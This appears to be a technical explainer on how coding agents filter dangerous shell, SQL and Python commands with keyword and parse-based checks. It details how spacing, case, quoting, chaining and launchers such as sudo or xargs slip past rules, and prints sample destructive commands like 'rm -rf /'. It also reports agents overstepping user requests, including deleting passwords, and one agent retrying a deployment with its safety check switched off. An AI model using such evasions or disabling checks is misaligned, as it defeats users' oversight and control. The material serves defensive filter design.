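# Keyword and Parse-Based Filters for Dangerous Commands in Language Model Output

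## What does a command filter check, and when?

A command filter reads model-written code before it runs and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. Most command filters are part of coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model works through a task by proposing commands and reading their output. An interpreter runs the commands. It is usually a shell, the text interface to an operating system, but it can also be a database engine or Python. A bad command can delete a folder or publish a password, and an agent may propose hundreds of commands in one session, so developers want software to catch the dangerous ones.

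Command filters come in two main types. A keyword filter searches the raw text for fixed strings, wildcards or regular expressions (patterns that can each match many strings). A parse-based filter parses the code and applies rules to its grammatical structure. Both run after the model writes the command and before the interpreter processes it, and many of their failures come from that timing.

The line `git status && git push` contains two commands for Git, a program that keeps the history of a folder of files. `git status` lists recent changes, while `git push` sends saved changes to a server, where other people may see them or build on them. The `&&` makes the shell run the second command only if the first succeeds. A developer might let an agent run `git status` at any time but want to approve `git push` before it runs.

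### From the model's output to the effect

A language model produces only text. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, stress that the model can propose a command but cannot execute it; other software has to run the command and return the output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints one such proposal. It is a record in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with one field for the name of the tool (`shell`) and another for the arguments, and the command sits inside the arguments as a string. For the running example the arguments would look like this:

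```
{"command": "git status && git push", "workdir": "/home/ana/project"}
```

The agent software extracts the command from the record, and the filter checks it. If the filter allows the command, the shell receives it and starts Git, and Git's output goes into the model's prompt for the next round. If the filter blocks the command, the agent software can send the model a refusal instead of the output, and the model can propose something else. The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another command.

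The filter is separate from the model. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions points out that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but do not change what the software permits. The information a filter receives depends on its design. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research filter that receives the command and enough information about the file system to resolve paths, but not the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning. Such a filter can recognise a push command but cannot determine whether the user asked for it.

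The text of a command does not determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what `clean` does, so the same command can delete leftover build files in one project and the source code in another. Similarly, `git push` can send a corrected typo or a file of passwords, depending on what someone committed beforehand.

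### One command in four forms

The model's output contains the command as a **character string** of 22 characters, including four spaces. The string doesn't mark `push` as an instruction to Git rather than, say, a word in a comment. A keyword filter searches this string.

The shell begins by cutting the string into **tokens**, units of code such as a command name, an option or an operator. Here there are five, four words and an operator:

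```
git    status    &&    git    push
```

Under the POSIX standard for shells, which The Open Group publishes, an unquoted blank ends a token and the shell then discards the blank. A character that can begin an operator, such as `&`, also ends the token before it. (Language models have tokens of their own, numbered fragments of text from the model's vocabulary, which are unrelated to these.)

A **parse tree** shows how the tokens fit together under the language's grammar:

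```
chain (run the right side only if the left side succeeds)
├── simple command
│   ├── git
│   └── status
├── &&
└── simple command
    ├── git
    └── push
```

The tree makes explicit that the line holds two commands, and that `push` is the first argument of the second one.

The last form is the **argument list**, the command name and its arguments as separate items, which is how a program receives them. The example yields two:

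```
["git", "status"]
["git", "push"]
```

The argument lists don't include `&&`, because the shell uses it to decide whether to start the second program and doesn't pass it to either run of Git. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, Codex compares its rules with argument lists like these, after splitting simple chains like this one. An argument list can still contain an unparsed string, though. An agent may start a new shell and pass it the whole line as one argument, as in `["bash", "-c", "git status && git push"]`, and a filter that checks only the command name will then find `bash`.

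### What the shell does to the line

Bash, the shell on most Linux systems, handles a line in stages. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the Bash manual, and the POSIX standard give essentially the same order:

1. The shell reads the line.
2. It splits the line into tokens, respecting quotation marks, and replaces any alias (a user's nickname for a command) with its full text.
3. It parses the tokens into simple commands and compound ones, such as chains and loops.
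4. It expands the words. Variables give way to their values, the shell splits unquoted results into separate words, and filename patterns such as `*.txt` give way to the names of matching files.
5. It removes the quotation marks.
6. It sets up redirections, which connect a command's input or output to a file.
7. It runs the command and usually waits for it to finish.

The running example has no variables, patterns or quotation marks, so the shell leaves its words unchanged. In `git push origin "$BRANCH"`, however, the variable `BRANCH` holds the name of the branch to push. A filter that runs before the shell receives the characters `$BRANCH`, while Git receives the variable's current value, such as `main` or `draft`. A rule against pushing to `main` therefore finds no `main` in the text, even when that is the value Git will receive. Splitting the text into tokens correctly doesn't help, because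 the standard forbids substitution at that stage, so the token still contains the dollar sign and quotation marks.

In *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Ramey compares Bash to a pipeline that transforms its data at every step. A filter placed before the pipeline checks the command before any of these transformations. Bash expands filename patterns after that check, and the result depends on the folder, so `ls *.txt` may give `ls` two arguments or two hundred. Claude Code asks the user about certain commands that contain an unquoted pattern because, as Anthropic explains, the pattern could expand into an option that changes what the program does.

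Shell expansion can itself run commands, so a filter that waits to inspect the final argument list may already have let part of the code run. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, for example, the shell runs `date` first and inserts its output into the line. A filter that must act before any effect occurs therefore has to check the text before expansion, and either predict the expansions or treat lines that contain them as suspicious.

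### Denylists, allowlists and referral

A denylist is a list of forbidden commands, and the filter lets everything else through or passes it to another check. An allowlist is a list of permitted commands, and the filter blocks everything else or refers it to a person. The filter should stop the example line if `git push` is on its denylist, or if `git status` is the only command on its allowlist. When a command is one that nobody anticipated, a denylist lets it through even if it is dangerous, while an allowlist holds it up even if it is harmless.

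Products combine allowlists and denylists and add a middle group of commands that need the user's approval. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Codex labels its decisions `forbidden`, `prompt` and `allow`, and applies the strictest one that matches. In both products, a rule that permits `git status` does not also permit `git push`.

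A person used to review commands in the middle group, but increasingly a second model does, partly because people who face many prompts stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made review by a second model the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 needed no review because they stayed within the sandbox, the operating system's limits on the files and network a running program can reach. The remaining 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

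A filter can also use a score to decide which commands to refer. The filter of Liu and colleagues adds up evidence of danger from a command's structure, its name and options, the paths it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. It allows commands with a low total and denies those with a high one. A total in between counts as a warning, and a language model then makes the final decision unless a single piece of evidence is already decisive. In their main test, only 23 of 549 commands reached the language model, so the average check took only about two milliseconds.

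### Mistakes and opponents

One of the two main sources of dangerous commands is the model's own mistakes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an agent does more than the user asked, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the user wants a folder tidied, and the agent deletes the temporary files along with the only copy of some production passwords. In about 7,500 trials over 500 scenarios, three products that let agents proceed freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on product and model. A fourth, which tends to stop and ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Every scenario was designed to contain a temptation, so these rates are useful for comparing products but are a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

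The other source is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or a project file, lead it to act for an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes: overeagerness, honest misunderstanding, prompt injection and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The engineers say they do not currently see the last of these in practice.

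A command filter is better at catching mistakes than at stopping attackers. A model that pushes code by mistake will most likely use the ordinary command, `git push`, which a simple rule will catch. An attacker who knows the rule can look for a form it does not cover. Anthropic states in its documentation that a deny rule covers the way the model usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program. The distinction between mistakes and attacks is not always clear, since an agent whose command is refused may try another way to finish the job. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with the check switched off, although it was improvising and had not studied the filter.

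The reviewing model of Trębacz and colleagues denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data (90.2% once the test included deletion and tampering). These results do not show that attackers are the easier problem, because a fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defence. People and automated systems that searched for weaknesses found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research build attacks to find where its own reviewing model fails. The model missed 12% of them, and 7% after repairs, but Anthropic warns against reading either figure as the miss rate on everyday traffic.

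### The four outcomes of a check

A command is either dangerous or harmless, and the filter either blocks it or lets it run, which gives four outcomes. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report for their full filter correspond to these counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 167 (true positives) | 53 (false negatives) | 220 |
| Harmless commands | 3 (false positives) | 326 (true negatives) | 329 |

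The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that the filter blocks, here 167 of 220, or 75.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it blocks, here 3 of 329, or 0.9%. Some authors give the false-negative rate instead, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

A detection rate means little on its own, because a filter that blocks everything detects every dangerous command. In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the company's reviewing model blocked 937 of them (89%). These rates don't show how much harmless work the testers or the model would have blocked.

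Blocked commands are harder to count when a filter can answer "ask", because someone has to decide whether that is a block. When Liu and colleagues switch off their second model, they treat every warning as a block, and the number of harmless commands blocked rises from three to six. Labelling commands as dangerous or harmless also takes judgement. Liu and colleagues' test labels each command by itself, but Wu and colleagues note that deleting the same files can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another.

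The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common dangerous commands are. In the table, two in five commands are dangerous, and nearly every block is correct. If an agent instead issued 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, the filter would block about 8 dangerous commands and 91 harmless ones at the same two rates, so more than nine in ten blocks would be false alarms.

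## Why do extra spaces and changed letter case defeat a keyword filter?

A keyword filter compares characters, but an interpreter discards some of them before running a command. Adding a second space between `git` and `push` changes the string, even though Git receives the same arguments. Whether this defeats a rule depends on how the filter matches text and on the language of the command.

### Three ways to match text

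Suppose a developer wants to approve every push, and the agent proposes `git push origin main`, which sends the branch `main` to the server nicknamed `origin`. The developer could write a rule to catch pushes as a fixed string, a wildcard pattern or a regular expression.

An exact substring search looks for a fixed run of characters anywhere in the text. With the rule `git push`, the filter compares the rule's eight characters one by one with the first eight of the command. If any pair differs, it moves along one character and tries again. A command that starts with `git push` matches on the first try. The search ignores where words begin and end, so the rule also matches `echo legit push`, which prints two words on the screen.

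Wildcard matching compares the whole text with a pattern, where `*` stands for any run of characters. The pattern `git push *` matches the example because the text starts with `git push` and a space, and the `*` matches the rest. It does not match `echo legit push`, which starts differently. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, `ls *` requires a space after `ls`, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program. With plain wildcard matching, `git status *` would match all of `git status && git push`, so Claude Code splits chained commands before it applies its rules.

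A regular expression describes a set of strings. In `\bgit\s+push\b`, `\s` stands for any whitespace character, `+` means one or more of them, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. The rule matches `git` and `push` separated by any amount of whitespace, but it does not match "legit push" because no word begins at the "g".

| Text of the command | `git push` as a substring | `git push *` as a wildcard | `\bgit\s+push\b` as a regular expression |
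|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | match | match | match |
| The same, with two spaces after `git` | no match | no match | match |
| The same, with a tab after `git` | no match | no match | match |
| The same, with an option between `git` and `push` | no match | no match | no match |
| `echo legit push` | match | no match | no match |

The developer could loosen the wildcard to `git*push*`, which matches the version with two spaces. But it also matches `git stash push`, which only sets unfinished work aside on the user's own machine.

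### Many strings, one command

Many different strings mean the same thing to the interpreter, and a rule that names one string covers only that one.

Even a short command has too many equivalent strings to list in a denylist. `git push origin main` has three gaps between words. If each gap holds one to ten blanks, and each blank is a space or a tab, a gap can take 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 forms. The whole line can take 2,046³ forms, about 8.6 billion, and Git receives the same argument list from all of them. The regular expression covers them because `\s+` matches any run of whitespace, but it covers only the variation that its author thought of. Git also accepts options before the word `push`, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule for commands beginning with `git push` does not match a push in that form.

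A missed spelling does more harm in a denylist than in an allowlist. In Anthropic's example, an allow rule is meant to let `curl`, a download program, fetch pages only from GitHub's `http` address. The rule no longer matches if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https`. The user is then usually asked an unnecessary question, whereas a deny rule that misses a spelling lets the dangerous command through.

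### Spaces between words

The shell treats several spaces between words the same as one. Under The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), a second space after `git` does not create an empty token, so Git still receives `push` as its first argument. Tabs work the same way, since GNU defines a blank as a space or a tab.

SQL, the language in which programs query and change databases, is looser still. According to PostgreSQL's *Lexical Structure*, part of the manual for a widely used database engine, a space, a tab or a new line can each separate two tokens, and a comment counts as whitespace. The database therefore treats these two commands as the same:

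```
UPDATE my_table SET a = 5;

UPDATE    my_table
    SET a = 5;
```

A substring rule for `UPDATE my_table` matches the command when a single space separates the two words, but misses it when they are separated by extra spaces or a line break. This can happen without an attacker, because people and models often split long SQL commands over several indented lines for readability.

In the shell, a new line normally ends the command, so a filter that treats new lines as ordinary spaces will suit SQL better than Bash.

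### Spaces around punctuation

In Python, spaces around punctuation are mostly optional. *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, states that two tokens need whitespace between them only if they could otherwise run together into a different token. For example, `ab` is one token and `a b` is two, but `+a` and `+ a` are each two tokens because no token `+a` exists.

The following two lines both empty a list called `scores`:

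```
scores.clear()
scores . clear ( )
```

Python splits each of them into the same five tokens: `scores`, the dot, `clear` and the two brackets. A substring rule for `.clear(` matches only the first line. A regular expression can allow optional whitespace at these points, as in `\.\s*clear\s*\(`, where `\s*` matches any amount of whitespace or none, and the backslashes before the dot and the bracket make them literal. This pattern works but is already harder to read than the code.

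Some spaces in Python matter. A space inside the operator `>=` ("greater than or equal to") makes the comparison invalid. Indentation determines which block a line belongs to, and whitespace inside a string is part of the text.

A missing space can defeat a rule as easily as an extra one. PostgreSQL does not require whitespace next to a special character if the result is unambiguous, so `SELECT*FROM my_table` is a valid query, but a rule for `SELECT *` with a space misses it. The shell needs no spaces around its operators either. It runs `git status&&git push` as two commands, but a filter that splits chains only at an `&&` with a space on each side treats it as one.

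The shell does not treat all punctuation as operators, though. `COUNT=5` sets a variable, but `COUNT = 5` makes the shell look for a program named `COUNT` and pass it the arguments `=` and `5`. Python's rule that spaces around `=` are optional would therefore be wrong for the shell.

### Spaces inside words

A space between the letters of a word changes the command. Given `l s`, the shell looks for a command named `l` and passes it the argument `s`, instead of running `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. If no command named `l` exists, the shell reports an error and does nothing else. Such a space also causes syntax errors in other languages, as in `pr int("hello")` in Python and `UPD ATE` in SQL.

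A command filter that lets `l s` through has not missed `ls`, because the interpreter won't join the letters back together. Added spaces are a problem for a filter for offensive language, since its text is meant for human readers, who can easily read "d e l e t e" as "delete".

The exception is when a later step removes the space. Another program might tidy the text after the check, or a person might copy the command from a chat window, take the space for a typing error and correct it. In both cases the filter has checked a different string from the one that runs. Moving the filter to the last step before the interpreter fixes the first case, but the filter can't control what a person types in their own terminal.

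### Letter case depends on the language

SQL ignores the case of its keywords. PostgreSQL's manual gives `uPDaTE my_TabLE SeT a = 5;` as a valid way to write the command above. `UPDATE` has six letters, so it can be written in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and a case-sensitive rule matches only one of them. The case of unquoted table and column names doesn't matter either, because PostgreSQL converts them to lower case. PostgreSQL keeps the case of quoted names, so `FOO`, `foo` and `"foo"` all refer to the same table, but `"Foo"` and `"FOO"` refer to two others.

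Databases differ in how they handle the case of unquoted names. The SQL standard converts these names to upper case, so `foo` is the same name as `"FOO"` under the standard but not in PostgreSQL. A filter that compares table names therefore has to account for which database will run the query.

In Python, by contrast, names and keywords are case-sensitive, so `print("hello")` works but `Print("hello")` fails unless someone has defined `Print`.

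Linux command names are also case-sensitive, because the shell finds most commands by the names of their program files. Microsoft's *Improved per-directory case sensitivity support in WSL* explains that Linux treats file names that differ only in case as different files, whereas Windows applications treat them as the same. On an ordinary Linux system, `ls` lists a folder but `LS` produces an error, so a filter that misses `LS` there lets nothing dangerous through.

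Case matters in a command's options too. `git branch -d` deletes a branch (a separate line of work) only if its changes have been merged elsewhere, while `git branch -D` deletes it regardless. A developer may want to allow the first and block the second.

PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, ignores the case of its own command names, so `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder, also works as `get-childitem` or `GET-CHILDITEM`. According to Microsoft's *about case sensitivity*, PowerShell ignores case as far as it can without breaking the operating system underneath. PowerShell also runs on Linux, where file names and environment variables remain case-sensitive, so one line can combine a case-insensitive command name with a case-sensitive file name.

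| Code | Case makes no difference in | Case matters in |
|---|---|---|
| SQL (PostgreSQL) | keywords, unquoted names | quoted names, text values |
| Python | prefixes that mark special kinds of string | keywords, names, text values |
| Bash on Linux | very little | command names, options, file names |
| PowerShell on Windows | its own command names, variables and, by default, file names | arguments to programs that distinguish case |
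| PowerShell on Linux | its own command names, variables | file names, environment variables |

The qualifier "by default" is needed because an administrator can make a single Windows folder case-sensitive, as Microsoft's *case sensitivity* describes. Two folders on the same computer can therefore follow different rules.

A filter that serves more than one interpreter has to choose the rule to suit each command. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, for example, uses one tool to pass commands to PowerShell on Windows and to Bash on other systems, according to *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*. Claude Code keeps separate rules for the two shells. When it matches PowerShell rules, it ignores case and translates common short names first, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem` also covers `gci`, `ls` and `dir`.

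### What normalisation repairs

The usual repair is normalisation, which means rewriting text to a standard form before checking it. A simple normaliser changes every letter to lower case and replaces each run of whitespace with one space:

```
before:   UPDATE     My_Table   SET  a = 5;
after:    update my_table set a = 5;
```

The rule's author writes it in the same standard form, here `update my_table`, so one short rule covers all 64 spellings of the keyword and any amount of space after it. Similarly, the 8.6 billion versions of `git push origin main` become one string, which the substring rule `git push` matches. For SQL without quotation marks or comments, these two steps handle nearly everything described above except spaces around punctuation.

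An ideal normaliser would give two pieces of code the same standard form exactly when the interpreter treats them alike. Lower-casing and collapsing spaces don't achieve this. They leave `scores.clear()` and `scores . clear ( )` as different strings, although Python treats them alike, and they turn some commands that do different things into the same string.

Lower-casing turns `git branch -D`, which forces deletion, into `git branch -d`, the safe form. A denylist meant to block the forced deletion will then also block the safe one and, more seriously, an allowlist meant to permit the safe deletion will also permit the forced one. Similarly, on Linux, permission to overwrite `notes.txt` would become permission to overwrite `Notes.txt`, a different file. It is therefore safer to ignore case only where the command's language does.

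Quoting, variables and encoding create further spellings of the same command, and neither lower-casing nor collapsing spaces removes them.

### Why deleting every space makes things worse

A developer who worries about `l s` may go further and delete all the spaces. Suppose the denylist contains `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files, and the agent proposes this:

```
echo "please save a seat for me"
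```

The command prints a sentence. Removing the spaces turns "for me" into "forme", which contains "rm", so the filter blocks the command. Any word ending in "r" followed by one beginning with "m" has the same effect. Such pairs are common in software work, as in "error message", "user manual" and "server memory".

False alarms of this kind also occur when the spaces are kept, because "form" and "alarm" contain "rm". The standard fix is to search for `rm` as a whole word, with the regular expression `\brm\b`. This fix fails when the spaces are deleted, because that removes the word boundaries. The command `rm draft.txt` becomes `rmdraft.txt`, which the whole-word search misses. The developer must then choose between a substring search that blocks sentences about error messages and a whole-word search that misses the deletion of a file.

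Deleting spaces has no offsetting benefit, because it is meant to recognise commands with spaces between their letters, and the shell does not run such commands. If a later program removes the spaces, the filter can run after that program and check its output.

### Quoted text, new lines and indentation

Collapsing several spaces into one is much less destructive, but it can still change the meaning of code. Inside quotation marks the shell keeps every space. These two commands print two different files, and the first file's name contains two spaces:

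```
cat "meeting  notes.txt"
cat "meeting notes.txt"
```

After collapsing, both commands are the same string. If the filter checks the collapsed copy and the agent software runs the original, the right file appears on the screen, but the filter may have applied the other file's rule. If the software runs the collapsed copy, the shell opens the wrong file or reports that the file doesn't exist. Software should therefore run the original and use the collapsed copy only for checking. The same problem occurs in PostgreSQL, where a quoted table name can contain spaces, and when searching a log for a phrase with unusual spacing.

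New lines need similar care. In the shell, a `#` at the start of a word begins a comment that lasts until the end of the line:

```
# send the corrected notes
git push
```

If a normaliser joins a shell comment to a `git push` on the next line, the result is one long comment. A filter that skips comments then finds no command to check, although the shell receives the original two lines and runs `git push`. Joining lines is usually harmless in SQL, but PostgreSQL reads `'foo'` and `'bar'` on successive lines as the single string `'foobar'` and rejects them when only spaces separate them.

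In Python, the spaces at the start of a line decide which instructions belong together:

```
if finished:
    save()
    print("done")
```

Here Python prints "done" only if the work has finished. Without the spaces before `print`, it would print "done" every time. A normaliser that strips leading spaces from each line turns both programs into the same text, so no later rule can distinguish them.

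A filter can limit the damage from rewriting a command by also keeping the original text. The filter of Liu and colleagues stores a command's original tokens beside the rewritten form, and its later checks can match either. They describe their aim as limited normalisation, not recovery of the command's full meaning. Keeping both forms prevents rewriting from hiding a match in the original, but a rule can still raise a false alarm by matching something that exists only in the rewritten copy.

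A normaliser can avoid most of these errors if it leaves quoted text alone, distinguishes a new line from a space and identifies which words are case-insensitive. To do that, it has to track where quotations, comments and words begin and end, which is the first step of parsing.

### What keyword filters do well

Keyword filters are fast. Liu and colleagues tested one made of 22 regular expressions, and it took an average of 0.01 milliseconds per command on their main test. Their own filter took 0.34 milliseconds without its second model, and a language model acting as judge took about 46 milliseconds. The keyword filter's time is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a command, so an agent can run the filter on every command, including those that other software will check again.

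The rules are also easy to read. Anyone who knows what `git push` does can understand a rule that contains those words, and when the filter blocks something, it can show the user the exact text that matched. For example, when Claude Code asks permission to run a test command, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again, and the prompt shows the rule it would save, such as `npm test *`. The same text and rules also always give the same result. However, rules become harder to read as people add exceptions, and a long regular expression can be harder to check than the command it is supposed to stop.

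A short list of specific phrases can leave most harmless work uninterrupted. In the main test, the 22 expressions blocked none of the 329 harmless commands but caught only 38 of the 220 dangerous ones. They did much better in another test, which mixed 123 pieces of attack code from Exploit-DB, a public archive, with an equal number of harmless commands. Their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of blocks that are correct, was 81.5%, compared with 66.3% for the researchers' full filter. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to stock phrases that published attacks repeat and a keyword search can find without knowing the context.

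Dangerous commands that a model writes by mistake also tend to contain stock phrases, since the model usually writes them as manuals and tutorials do.

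## How does a parse-based filter reach a decision?

A parse-based filter turns the text into argument lists and applies its rules to those lists. Parsing removes the spaces between words that defeat substring rules, and it keeps quoted text together. Most of the difficulty is in producing the right lists and deciding what to do with code that doesn't yield any.

### The algorithm

The general method has seven steps. Products leave out some of them and add others.

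1. Parse the text into a tree, using the grammar of the interpreter that will run it.
2. If the text does not parse, or contains a grammatical form the filter does not know, block it or ask a person.
3. Walk the whole tree, including the branches inside loops, brackets and substitutions.
4. Extract every simple command as an argument list.
5. Unwrap commands that only launch another command. For example, `timeout 30 git push`, which stops the push if it takes longer than 30 seconds, becomes `git push`.
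6. Apply the rules to each argument list.
7. Return the strictest result.

In pseudocode:

```
check(code):
    if code is longer than the limit:            return ask
    tree = parse(code), giving up after a set time
    if there is no tree, or it has an error:     return ask
    if tree has a form not in KNOWN_FORMS:       return ask
    if tree has no simple command:               return ask

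    results = []
    for each simple command in tree:
        add judge(its argument list) to results
    return strictest(results)

judge(args):
    if args starts a shell with a script:        return check(script)
    if args[0] is a known launcher:              return judge(launched command)
    results = decisions of all rules that match args
    if results is empty:                         return ask
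    return strictest(results)                    # block > ask > allow
```

The two functions call each other because an argument can itself be a script, which the filter must also parse. Each such call works on a shorter piece of code, so the process ends.

The check for a tree without commands is easy to forget. If a programmer starts with the decision `allow` and makes it stricter only when a command requires it, a text that yields no commands will pass. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft standard for the permission check in the company's Copilot software kit, forbids treating an empty list of commands as permission.

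### The spacing examples

Suppose the rules allow `git status`, `git add` and `echo`, ask about `git push`, and block `rm`. Each rule matches any argument list that begins with its words. The algorithm then gives these results:

| Text | Argument lists | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | `["git", "push", "origin", "main"]` | ask |
| The same, with two spaces or a tab after `git` | `["git", "push", "origin", "main"]` | ask |
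| `git status&&git push` | `["git", "status"]` and `["git", "push"]` | ask |
| `echo legit push` | `["echo", "legit", "push"]` | allow |
| `echo "please save a seat for me"` | `["echo", "please save a seat for me"]` | allow |
| `l s` | `["l", "s"]` | ask, because no rule matches |

The first two rows give the same list because the parser, like the shell, discards the blanks between tokens, so later rules cannot depend on them. Unlike a simple normaliser, the parser preserves quoted spaces and letter case.

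GitHub's draft requires tests of how the parser treats blanks and quotation marks. In one test, the tester changes the blanks around a command's words and operators and checks that the parser still extracts the same command names. In another, the tester moves an operator inside quotation marks and checks that the parser no longer splits the command there.

### A safe command joined to a dangerous one

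OpenAI explains the splitting of commands with this example from its Codex documentation:

```
["bash", "-lc", "git add . && rm -rf /"]
```

The first half of the script marks the changes in the current folder for the next save. The second half tries to delete every file on the computer. Under the rules above, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. `judge` finds that the list starts a shell with a script, and passes the script to `check`.
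2. `check` parses the script into a chain of two simple commands.
3. It extracts `["git", "add", "."]` and `["rm", "-rf", "/"]`.
4. The first list matches the rule for `git add`, which gives `allow`. The second matches the rule for `rm`, which gives `block`.
5. The strictest result is `block`, so the shell never receives the script.

Without a rule for `rm`, the second result would be `ask`, and the rule for `git add` alone would still not allow the script to run.

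Judging each command separately assumes that safe commands stay safe in combination. OpenAI (2025) adopted this assumption when it changed Codex's code to treat two independently safe expressions as safe when joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. Before the change, Codex could approve a standalone text search but not the same search followed by `|| true`, which only keeps a failed search from counting as an error.

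Commands that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, as with `cd`, which moves to another folder, and `git status`. A folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, so running Git after moving to an unfamiliar folder can run someone else's code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore asks for approval when the two commands appear together, even if each is read-only. A filter that judges commands one at a time needs a few extra rules for combinations like this.

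### Splitting text is not parsing

A filter that splits text at every operator, without parsing it, can mistake quoted text for commands. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, used to split the commands its agent proposed this way. Visual Studio Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) explains that the method failed on `echo "a|b|c"`, which only prints the text `a|b|c`. The editor split this line into three supposed commands because `|`, when outside quotation marks, passes one command's output to the next.

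The method also could not reliably find commands nested inside others, so the developers refused automatic approval to any line with a pair of parentheses, a pair of curly brackets or backticks, all of which can enclose further commands. The release replaced the splitting with a parser, using one grammar for PowerShell and a Bash grammar for every other shell. The parser let the editor find nested commands and most of the files that a command's output would overwrite.

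GitHub's draft describes a method between cutting and full parsing. Its recogniser reads the text one character at a time and tracks which of four states it is in: at the top level, inside single quotes, inside double quotes, or inside a substitution such as `$(date)`. It splits the text only at the top level. In `echo "a|b|c"`, it enters the double-quote state at the first quotation mark and returns to the top level at the second, so it doesn't split at either bar and finds one command, `echo`.

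The recogniser then skips variable assignments at the start of each piece and takes the first remaining word as the command name. It handles words such as `if` and `then` specially. The command name is enough for a rule about which programs may run, but not for a rule about their arguments.

### Unwrapping

Many commands do nothing except start another command under particular conditions. If the filter stopped at the first word, a rule for `npm test` would not cover `timeout 30 npm test`, even though both run the same tests.

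Claude Code has a list of such launchers that it removes before comparing a command with its rules. Users cannot change the list, which includes `timeout`, `time` (which measures how long a command takes), `nice` (which lowers its priority) and `nohup` (which keeps it running after the user logs out).

Unwrapping is riskier for allow rules than for deny rules. A deny rule for a command should still apply when the command runs under `sudo`, but an allow rule should not, because `sudo` runs the command with an administrator's rights. safecmd, a Python library that checks Bash commands against an allowlist, permits `ls` but rejects `sudo ls`. runok, another open-source filter, unwraps `sudo` and applies its rules to the command inside. Users of such a filter have to make sure that an allow rule for the inner command does not also let it run with an administrator's rights.

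Claude Code treats variables set at the start of a command with the same caution. For example, `NODE_ENV=test npm test` sets a variable for one test run. An allow rule for `npm test` covers this line because `NODE_ENV` is on a list of variables that Anthropic considers safe. If the line sets a variable that isn't on the list, the allow rule doesn't apply. A deny rule applies whatever the variable is, because setting a variable doesn't make a forbidden command acceptable.

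To unwrap a launcher, the filter has to separate the launcher's own arguments from the inner command. For example, `xargs` builds commands from a list it receives. Claude Code unwraps `xargs grep pattern` and applies the user's rules for `grep`, a text search program. If `xargs` has options of its own, Claude Code does not determine where they end. It treats the line as an `xargs` command, so the rules for `grep` do not apply.

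Some launchers are program options. `find` searches for files, but its `-exec` option runs a command on each file it finds. *safecmd* extracts and checks that inner command too, so it allows `find . -exec ls {} \;`, which lists every file found, but rejects the same line with `rm` in place of `ls`. In Claude Code, a general allow rule for `find` does not cover searches with `-exec`, so the user has to approve them or write a rule for the exact command.

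No list of launchers is complete. Anthropic warns that `devbox run`, which runs a command in a prepared development environment, is not on Claude Code's list. A rule that allows `devbox run *` therefore allows any command after `run`. Anthropic advises including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`.

### How Codex applies its rules

Codex splits only simple scripts. According to OpenAI, it uses tree-sitter, a parser library common in text editors, and splits a script only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If it contains a variable, a substitution, a redirection, a filename pattern or a loop, Codex keeps the script whole and treats it as one command with three items:

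```
["bash", "-lc", "<full script>"]
```

Codex splits `git status && git push` into two argument lists, but it keeps `git push origin "$BRANCH"` whole, in a list that begins with `bash`. A rule that allows `git push` does not match that list, because the rule begins with `git`. This prevents the rule from approving a push whose destination depends on a variable that Codex has not read.

A rule that forbids `git push` also fails to match a script that is kept whole, because the rule starts with `git` and the script does not. OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy*, a guide to the rule engine, specifies that the engine returns no decision when no rule matches. Codex's sandbox and approval settings then determine whether the script runs. A user who relies on a `forbidden` rule therefore needs settings strict enough for scripts the rule doesn't match.

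Filling this gap with a rule that allows `["bash", "-lc"]` would be a mistake, because the rule would match every script that Codex keeps whole, and those are the scripts it is least able to parse.

Each rule is a list of words that a command must begin with. An element of the list can be a single word or a set of alternatives. OpenAI (2026) prints this rule, among others, from its own use of Codex:

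```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

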